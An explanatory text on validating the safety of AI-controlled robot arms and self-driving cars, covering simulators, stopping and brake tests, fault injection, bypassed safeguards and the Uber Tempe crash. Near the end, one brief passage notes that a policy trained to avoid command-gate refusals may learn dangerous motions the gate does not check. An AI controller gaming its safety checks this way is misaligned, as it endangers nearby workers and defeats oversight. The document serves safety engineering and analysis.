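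These results support using simulation to decide which of two policies is better. A safety calculation requires the actual failure rate, which a simulator can get wrong even when its results correlate highly with real ones. For example, a simulator that showed only a tenth of each policy's real collisions would still have a correlation of 1.

Three of these six simulators understate task success, but a simulator that does so can still understate danger. If the simulated gripper keeps failing to pick up the casting, for example, the arm can never throw it. All six papers measure how well robots complete tasks, so they provide little direct evidence about whether a simulated stop function behaves like a real one.

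### Testing Gemini Robotics in a video model

Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) describes one of the larger comparisons. The researchers took Veo, a model that generates video, and trained it further on robot data. Given an image of a scene and a series of planned robot movements, it generates what four cameras would show. The policy responds to these generated images as it would to real ones.

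The researchers compared eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on five tasks for a two-armed robot, using over 1,600 real trials. In familiar scenes, the video model ranked the policies accurately but underestimated their success rates. The researchers then edited the scenes to change the background, add soft toys as distractions, or introduce an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle. For the best policy, the video model correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would cause the most trouble and distractions the least. The correlation with the real results was 0.86.

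The most useful part for safety is a search for dangerous behaviour. A language model helped to select scenes where the hazard depends on both the image and the instruction, such as an ambiguous request near a sharp object. When the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!", the simulated robot reached for the block and touched a person's hand. When told to close a laptop, it closed the lid on scissors lying on the keyboard. The researchers recreated these scenes with props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe way.

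Such a search can expose hazards that the analysts didn't think of, and it is much safer than testing an untried policy near people's hands. But the paper reports only examples, not how often the search misses hazards. The video model also has trouble with contact between objects, especially small ones, which matters because an arm injures people by hitting or crushing them. The model sometimes makes an object appear from nowhere as well.

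Each simulated episode also lasts only eight seconds, so 1,600 of them add up to less than four hours. Showing a failure rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour would take 13.5 billion such episodes without a failure, and the result would again apply only to the world as the video model simulates it.

### Correcting a simulator with real trials

A small number of real trials can correct a simulator's average. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, run some trials in matching pairs, one real and one simulated, and many more in simulation only. Their method, SureSim, estimates the real success rate as

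average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) in the pairs

Suppose the policy succeeds in 70% of all simulated trials. In the paired trials, it succeeds in 80% of the real ones and 68% of the simulated ones. The correction is therefore 12 percentage points, which makes the estimated real success rate 82%. The method also gives a confidence interval, which is wider if the simulator is poor but still valid.

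The researchers tested this with a robot arm and about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, using 60 pairs for each estimate:

| Policy | Correlation within pairs | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| A policy trained to pick up a tomato, tested on other objects | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| A general policy, four starting positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| The same general policy, three starting positions | −0.05 | None |

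The last two rows differ only in whether the tests included one difficult starting position. The simulator correctly showed that this position was harder than the others, which accounted for most of the correlation. Without that position, the simulator could not predict which of the remaining trials would succeed. A simulator can therefore look accurate because some test cases are obviously harder than others.

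Adding simulated trials narrowed the confidence interval only up to a point. For the policy trained on the tomato, 700 extra simulated trials narrowed it from 0.187 to 0.16. For the general policy, it stopped shrinking after about 5,000 simulated trials, even though the researchers ran up to 50,000. The remaining uncertainty came from estimating the simulator's error with 60 pairs of real and simulated trials, and only more real trials would have reduced it.

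This makes the method useful for ordinary success rates but not for very rare failures. Suppose a stop function never fails in a billion simulated stops, and the real and simulated results agree in all 60 pairs. By the 3/n rule, the real machine could still fail in up to 5% of the cases where the simulated one stops, and the billion simulated stops don't reduce this figure.

### How regulators judge a simulator

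The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles set out how a manufacturer can show that a simulator is credible enough to support approval. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the manufacturer has to:

- explain what the simulation is for, what it assumes and where it stops being valid;
- justify how far the simulated results may differ from real ones;
- compare the two in a documented set of scenarios;
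- identify the parameters that affect the results most, and estimate the uncertainty in the results;
- add safety margins to allow for that uncertainty;
- keep every version of the simulator that produced data for certification.

The manufacturer collects this evidence in a "simulation handbook" for the approval authority. The authority assesses the documents and may run its own physical tests.

The rules do not set a correlation or maximum error that every simulator must meet. This is reasonable, because a braking model and a model of rain on a camera need different measures, and an error of ten centimetres may matter in a car park but not on an empty motorway. But as a result, the manufacturer proposes the standard the authority will use to judge its simulator. The authority therefore needs enough expertise to challenge the proposal, and its option to run physical tests is an important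 safeguard.

The manufacturer must choose enough validation scenarios for the simulator to perform the same way outside them. This requirement is particularly hard to meet because no finite set of comparisons can guarantee it. In *X2Real*, for example, a simulator that had matched reality well on general tasks was much less accurate on precision tasks.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the vehicle rules in March 2026 but left the section on simulation unchanged. The amendment is a step towards approving vehicles with automated valet parking in unlimited numbers. The earlier scheme allowed only 1,500 registrations a year for each vehicle type. Without that limit, an error in a simulator could affect many more vehicles.

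A United Nations forum adopted a framework for driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must show that their test environments, including virtual ones, meet strict credibility criteria. The binding regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July, and it will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. Draft guidance listed by GlobalAutoRegs also covers frameworks for judging simulations.

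These rules apply to road vehicles, but the builder of a packing robot can use the same approach. If the arm's simulated stopping times are up to 0.03 seconds shorter than the measured ones, the builder can add 0.03 seconds to every simulated result. At a walking speed of 1,600 millimetres per second, this moves the light curtain 48 millimetres further from the arm. The margin depends on the accuracy of the measurements, and new brakes or a heavier gripper would make them out of date.

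## Physical tests and changes after deployment

A simulator's safety margin depends on stopping times measured on the real machine. Only physical tests can show whether the packing robot's brakes hold and whether it is wired correctly. The builder runs these tests before the robot goes into service. After that, brakes wear, workers rearrange the bench and developers retrain the policy, so the factory has to repeat some of the tests.

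### Stopping distance and brakes

Robot makers publish stopping times and distances. Epson's *Stopping Time and Stopping Distance at Emergency Stop* follows a method from the robot standard ISO 10218-1, with stops at 33%, 66% and 100% of speed, load and arm extension. According to Fraunhofer's *User Manual SSMPlugin* (2022), braking time and distance depend heavily on all three variables. Epson's figures are for one joint moving at a time, whereas a learned policy usually moves several at once.

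Yaskawa's *Stopping Angle And Time At The Emergency Stop* gives mean values for category 0 stops and states that actual values may differ. Many stops take longer than the mean, so the builder can't use it to position a light curtain and still has to measure the worst case on the actual arm.

That result gets out of date. If brake wear lengthens the arm's stopping time from 0.30 to 0.36 seconds, the light curtain's required distance grows from 608 to 704 millimetres, and the arm may show no other sign of a problem. Yaskawa recommends checking the stopping path once a year and notes that wear depends on the number of category 0 stops. Pilz (2026), which sells such measurements, says that changes in tooling, load or speed can also lengthen stopping distances. Universal Robots' *Testing Stopping Performance* exempts arms that monitor their own stopping time or distance as a safety function, if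 the risk reduction is based on that function.

The brakes also have to hold the arm once it has stopped. ABB's *Brake testing* (2023) describes a simple check in which a technician moves each joint to the position where the weight pulls hardest, switches off the motors and watches whether the arm stays in place. This shows that the brake can hold the load on the day of the test, but doesn't measure how much more it could hold.

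DGUV's *Gravity-loaded axes* (2021) asks for a margin. Where people reach under a raised load, the control system should test the brake with 1.3 times the load torque at least every eight hours or once a shift. For a ten-kilogram casting 1.2 metres from the shoulder joint, leaving out the weight of the arm, the test torque is

1.3 × 10 × 9.81 × 1.2 = 153 newton metres

A brake that passes its test may still take longer than before to stop a moving arm, because friction behaves differently in motion. DGUV therefore prefers category 1 stops, so that the brakes only have to hold the arm. It also asks the builder to simulate a defective brake during commissioning, to check that the test detects the defect and the control system reacts correctly.

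### Injected faults and power cuts

A wiring diagram can be correct even if the electrician has connected two wires the wrong way round. The builder therefore creates faults on purpose, one at a time, with nobody near the arm:

| Fault | Correct response |
|---|---|
| Cut one wire of the emergency stop button | The arm stops and can't restart |
| Connect the button's two circuits to each other | The test pulses reveal the short circuit, and the arm stops |
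| Hold one contactor closed, then press the button | The other contactor cuts the power, and the safety controller blocks a restart |
| Unplug an encoder while its joint is moving | The drives remove the torque |
| Freeze the AI computer in mid-swing, then interrupt the light curtain | The arm stops as quickly as usual |
| Cut the mains with the arm extended and fully loaded | The brakes hold, the gripper keeps the casting, and nothing moves when the power returns |
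| Unplug the network at full speed | The arm stops if its safety signals use the network, and ignores old commands after reconnection |

The tester should also lower the supply voltage slowly, because some components stop working before others. A sudden power cut doesn't show what the arm does when its computer has failed but its drives are still running.

Testing single faults is not always enough, because operating one device can hide a fault in another. Pilz (2026) regularly finds possible "fault masking" of this kind on machines in use, as well as wrongly positioned light curtains and scanners. Suppose two guard doors have their switches wired in series, and one of the two contacts on door A sticks closed. When someone opens door A, only one circuit opens, so the safety relay detects the fault and blocks a restart. If someone then closes door A and opens and closes door B, both circuits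 open and close correctly. This clears the fault in the relay and allows a restart, although door A now depends on a single contact. Finding this problem requires testing the doors in sequence or giving each door its own input.

### Stops that nobody uses

An emergency stop button may go unpressed for a year. On many buttons, the contacts are in a separate block fixed to the back. If the block comes loose, its contacts can stay closed, and pressing the button then has no effect. The diagnostics don't detect the fault because current still flows and the test pulses return normally.

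Some electronic diagnostics also require triggering the stop. SEW-Eurodrive's *Requirements for operation* says that the advanced diagnostics for the drive's safe torque off function run only when the input signal changes. The user must therefore trigger the function at least once every 12 months for PL d and every 24 hours for PL e.

A proof test can find both kinds of failure because it covers the whole stop path. Someone presses the button while the arm is moving, checks that the arm stops and times the stop. Other tests can reveal that a forklift has knocked a light curtain out of position or that someone has changed a protective distance.

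*Maintenance*, part of an ABB manual, cites a recommendation from Europe's notified bodies for two-channel systems with electromechanical outputs, such as contactors. They recommend a proof test at least every month if the function has to meet PL e or SIL 3, and every 12 months if it has to meet PL d or SIL 2.

### What more frequent tests achieve

The benefit of a shorter interval depends on how often the safety function has to act. For a single channel with 0.00876 dangerous failures a year, the accident-rate formula gives:

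| Interval between tests | Accidents a year with 1 demand a year | Accidents a year with 52 demands a year |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.003 | 0.0086 |
| One month | 0.0004 | 0.007 |
| One day | 0.00001 | 0.0006 |

At one demand a year, monthly tests reduce the accident rate to about a ninth, because a test will usually reveal a failure before the next demand. At 52 demands a year, they reduce it only to about four fifths, because the next demand comes after a week on average, usually before the next test. A factory with such frequent demands needs daily tests or a second channel.

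The table assumes that each test finds every failure. If monthly tests miss a tenth of them, for example because the tester checks the relay but never presses the button, only a demand can reveal the missed failures. At one demand a year, they add

0.1 × 0.00876 = 0.0009 accidents a year

and the total rises from 0.0004 to 0.0012. Making the test complete is then worth more than making it more frequent.

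Test results also show whether the assumed failure rate was right. Lundteigen recommends regularly recalculating the rate from the dangerous failures found, then shortening or lengthening the test interval. At 0.00876 failures per arm per year, a factory should expect about one failure in 100 arm-years. If it finds five, it can test more often for now, but it should also consider replacing the parts, because testing more often does not make the equipment more reliable.

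### What a model update changes

A retrained policy can make a machine more dangerous even if the safety function is unchanged, because it may trigger that function more often. If these demands rise from one a year to one a week, the accident rate with monthly tests rises about 19-fold, from 0.0004 to 0.007 a year. With yearly tests it would rise less than threefold, but from a much higher starting point.

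The new policy may also move the arm faster or lift heavier loads. At the same deceleration, doubling the speed doubles the braking time and quadruples the braking distance. If the arm starts picking up 14-kilogram castings instead of 10-kilogram ones, the load torque at the shoulder rises from 118 to 165 newton metres. The daily brake test at 153 newton metres would then no longer show that the brake can hold the load.

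New abilities can also bring new hazards. If a policy has learned to hand parts directly to the packer, the packer has to be within the machine's reach, which the light curtain was there to prevent. Measuring stopping times would not reveal this hazard, so someone has to repeat the hazard analysis.

Lundteigen describes how plants review changes to the safety system, including software, hardware, operating procedures and test intervals. Even a new setpoint may require a revised risk assessment. But a new policy is not part of the safety system, so a factory that reviews only changes to that system could miss it. A more complete list for the packing bench might be:

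| Change | Tests and checks |
|---|---|
| Retrained policy, same task, with safety-rated limits on speed, range and load | Regression tests in simulation, a few physical stops, close attention to the logs in the first weeks |
| Retrained policy without such limits | The same, plus stopping time and distance at the new worst motion |
| New task or new kind of object | Hazard analysis, command-gate rules, stopping distance and brake test with the new load |
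| New gripper | Reach, stopping distance, brakes, the arm length stored in the speed monitor |
| New program or setting in the safety controller | Every safety function it affects, with injected faults |
| New network equipment | Response time, loss of connection at full speed |
| Repaired brake or replaced contactor | Brake test or restart block, then stopping time |
| Moved bench, fence or walkway | Approach paths, position of the light curtain |

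The first two rows show why safety-rated limits are useful to developers who update their policy every week. If the builder measures the stopping distance at the highest speed and load that the limits allow, the result holds for any policy until the hardware changes. Without such limits, the developers have to work out the worst motion that each new policy could produce, which is difficult for a learned model.

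### Safeguards that people switch off

A safety function protects no one while it is switched off, even if it has passed all its tests. Between 2020 and 2022, German researchers surveyed 839 people, mostly workplace safety professionals. According to DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, respondents estimated that workers had defeated safeguards on 27.2% of machines, permanently on 10% and for particular tasks on 17.2%.

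Most of the reasons for bypassing safeguards are practical. Respondents said bypassing was most common during finding and clearing faults (63.3%), setup and adjustment (52.1%), and repair (51.1%). In these tasks, a worker often needs to watch the machine move from close up, which is impossible if a guard stops it whenever the door opens. Movable guards were bypassed most often. Light barriers and similar devices were bypassed least often, probably because they get in the way less.

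Just over half the respondents said that a superior had known about a defeated safeguard. Where superiors tolerated the practice, 36.8% reported an accident caused by it, compared with 17.9% elsewhere. Manufacturers can also set a bad example, as 21.3% of respondents had seen a manufacturer's staff defeat safeguards, mostly during installation and test runs.

These are estimates from people who chose to take part, so the exact percentages may be unreliable. Companies that tolerate bypassing may also be careless in other ways that cause accidents. Still, bypassing is clearly common and has been for a long time. Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues investigated it in *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (2006), and DGUV says that over a third of safeguards on metalworking machines were bypassed then. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) puts the resulting injuries in Germany at about 10,000 a year.

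Even brief bypassing can cause more accidents than all the calculated failures. If the packer disables the stop function for one hour in every 100 and a demand occurs every week, demands that occur while the function is off will cause about 0.52 accidents a year. This is 60 times the rate for a single channel with yearly tests. The real figure could be higher, because people disable a safeguard when they want to work close to the machine.

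An AI controller that often drops castings or jams the gripper gives workers more faults to clear, and so more reasons to bypass the guard. The best remedy is a safe way to do the work, such as a slow mode in which the arm moves only while the worker holds down a switch. The survey's respondents most often chose "intelligent safeguards", including cameras that distinguish people from machinery. Such cameras may well reduce bypassing, provided they rarely fail to detect a person.

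### The Uber collision in Tempe

Engineers can also disable a safety function on purpose, for reasons that seem sound at the time. On 18 March 2018, a Volvo test vehicle driven by Uber's self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Volvo had equipped the car with automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians, but Uber had set this system to switch off whenever its own software was driving.

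The Los Angeles Times (2018) quoted the first published explanation from a preliminary report: "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". The final report by the NTSB, the US transport safety board, gives two more specific reasons. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misinterpret each other's signals. The car's brake module also had no rule for which system should take priority if both commanded braking.

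Uber's software did not fully replace what it had switched off:

| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | The radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s | The classification keeps changing between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and each change discards her previous movement |
| 1.2 s | The software recognises an emergency but withholds braking for one second, in case of a false alarm |
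| 0.2 s | It sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown, because its permitted braking can't prevent the collision |
| 0.02 s | The operator, who had been looking down, takes the steering wheel |

The car travelled about 19 metres during the second in which the software withheld braking. It hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h). The operator, who was supposed to be the backup, had been streaming a television show on a phone.

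Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path with its own braking system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but a physical test supports its results. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle testing organisation, drove the same model at a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

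The NTSB concluded that disabling the system without fully replacing it had removed a layer of protection. When Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, it kept Volvo's braking active and moved its own radars to another frequency. It also gradually removed the one-second delay and reported no increase in hard braking from false alarms. The software had improved in other ways by then, so this doesn't prove the delay had always been unnecessary.

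The conflict between the two braking systems should have prompted a redesign of the connection between them. On the packing bench, any stop request overrides every command to move, so the AI controller and the safety controller never conflict over priority.

### What logs can reveal

Lundteigen describes systems that record when safety functions act, how quickly valves respond and whether they reach the right position. A similar log for the robot arm would show how often demands occur, which the designer could only guess beforehand. If the stopping time slowly increases, the brakes may be wearing out. If the log never shows a guard door opening on a machine that jams every day, someone has probably bypassed the door's switch.

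The command gate should record each refusal with the rule that caused it, the command and the version of the policy. After an update, engineers can check whether the new policy breaks a particular rule more often. Small changes may be due to chance. A rise from 20 to 25 refusals a month is within normal variation, but a rise to 40 would deserve an investigation.

Fewer refusals do not always mean a safer policy. If developers train the policy to avoid refusals, it may learn dangerous motions that the gate doesn't check. A log also has no entry for a person the sensors never detected, so engineers need other evidence, such as workers' reports of near misses.

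Someone also has to review the logs. Uber's cars had cameras facing the operator, but supervisors told the NTSB that they rarely reviewed the videos. On the night of the collision, the operator was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. Regular reviews could have revealed operators' phone use before the fatal collision.

Before the collision, Uber's test fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times. By the 3/n rule, 50,000 trips without a death would show only that fewer than one trip in about 17,000 is fatal, and only for the same software and traffic conditions.

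For a stop function, the number of demands matters more than the number of years. If an arm has run for ten years without an accident but its stop function has acted only 20 times, the function could still fail about one time in seven. A log of 5,000 successful stops would put the failure rate below about one in 1,700, provided the log records the arm coming to a standstill and not just the command to stop.
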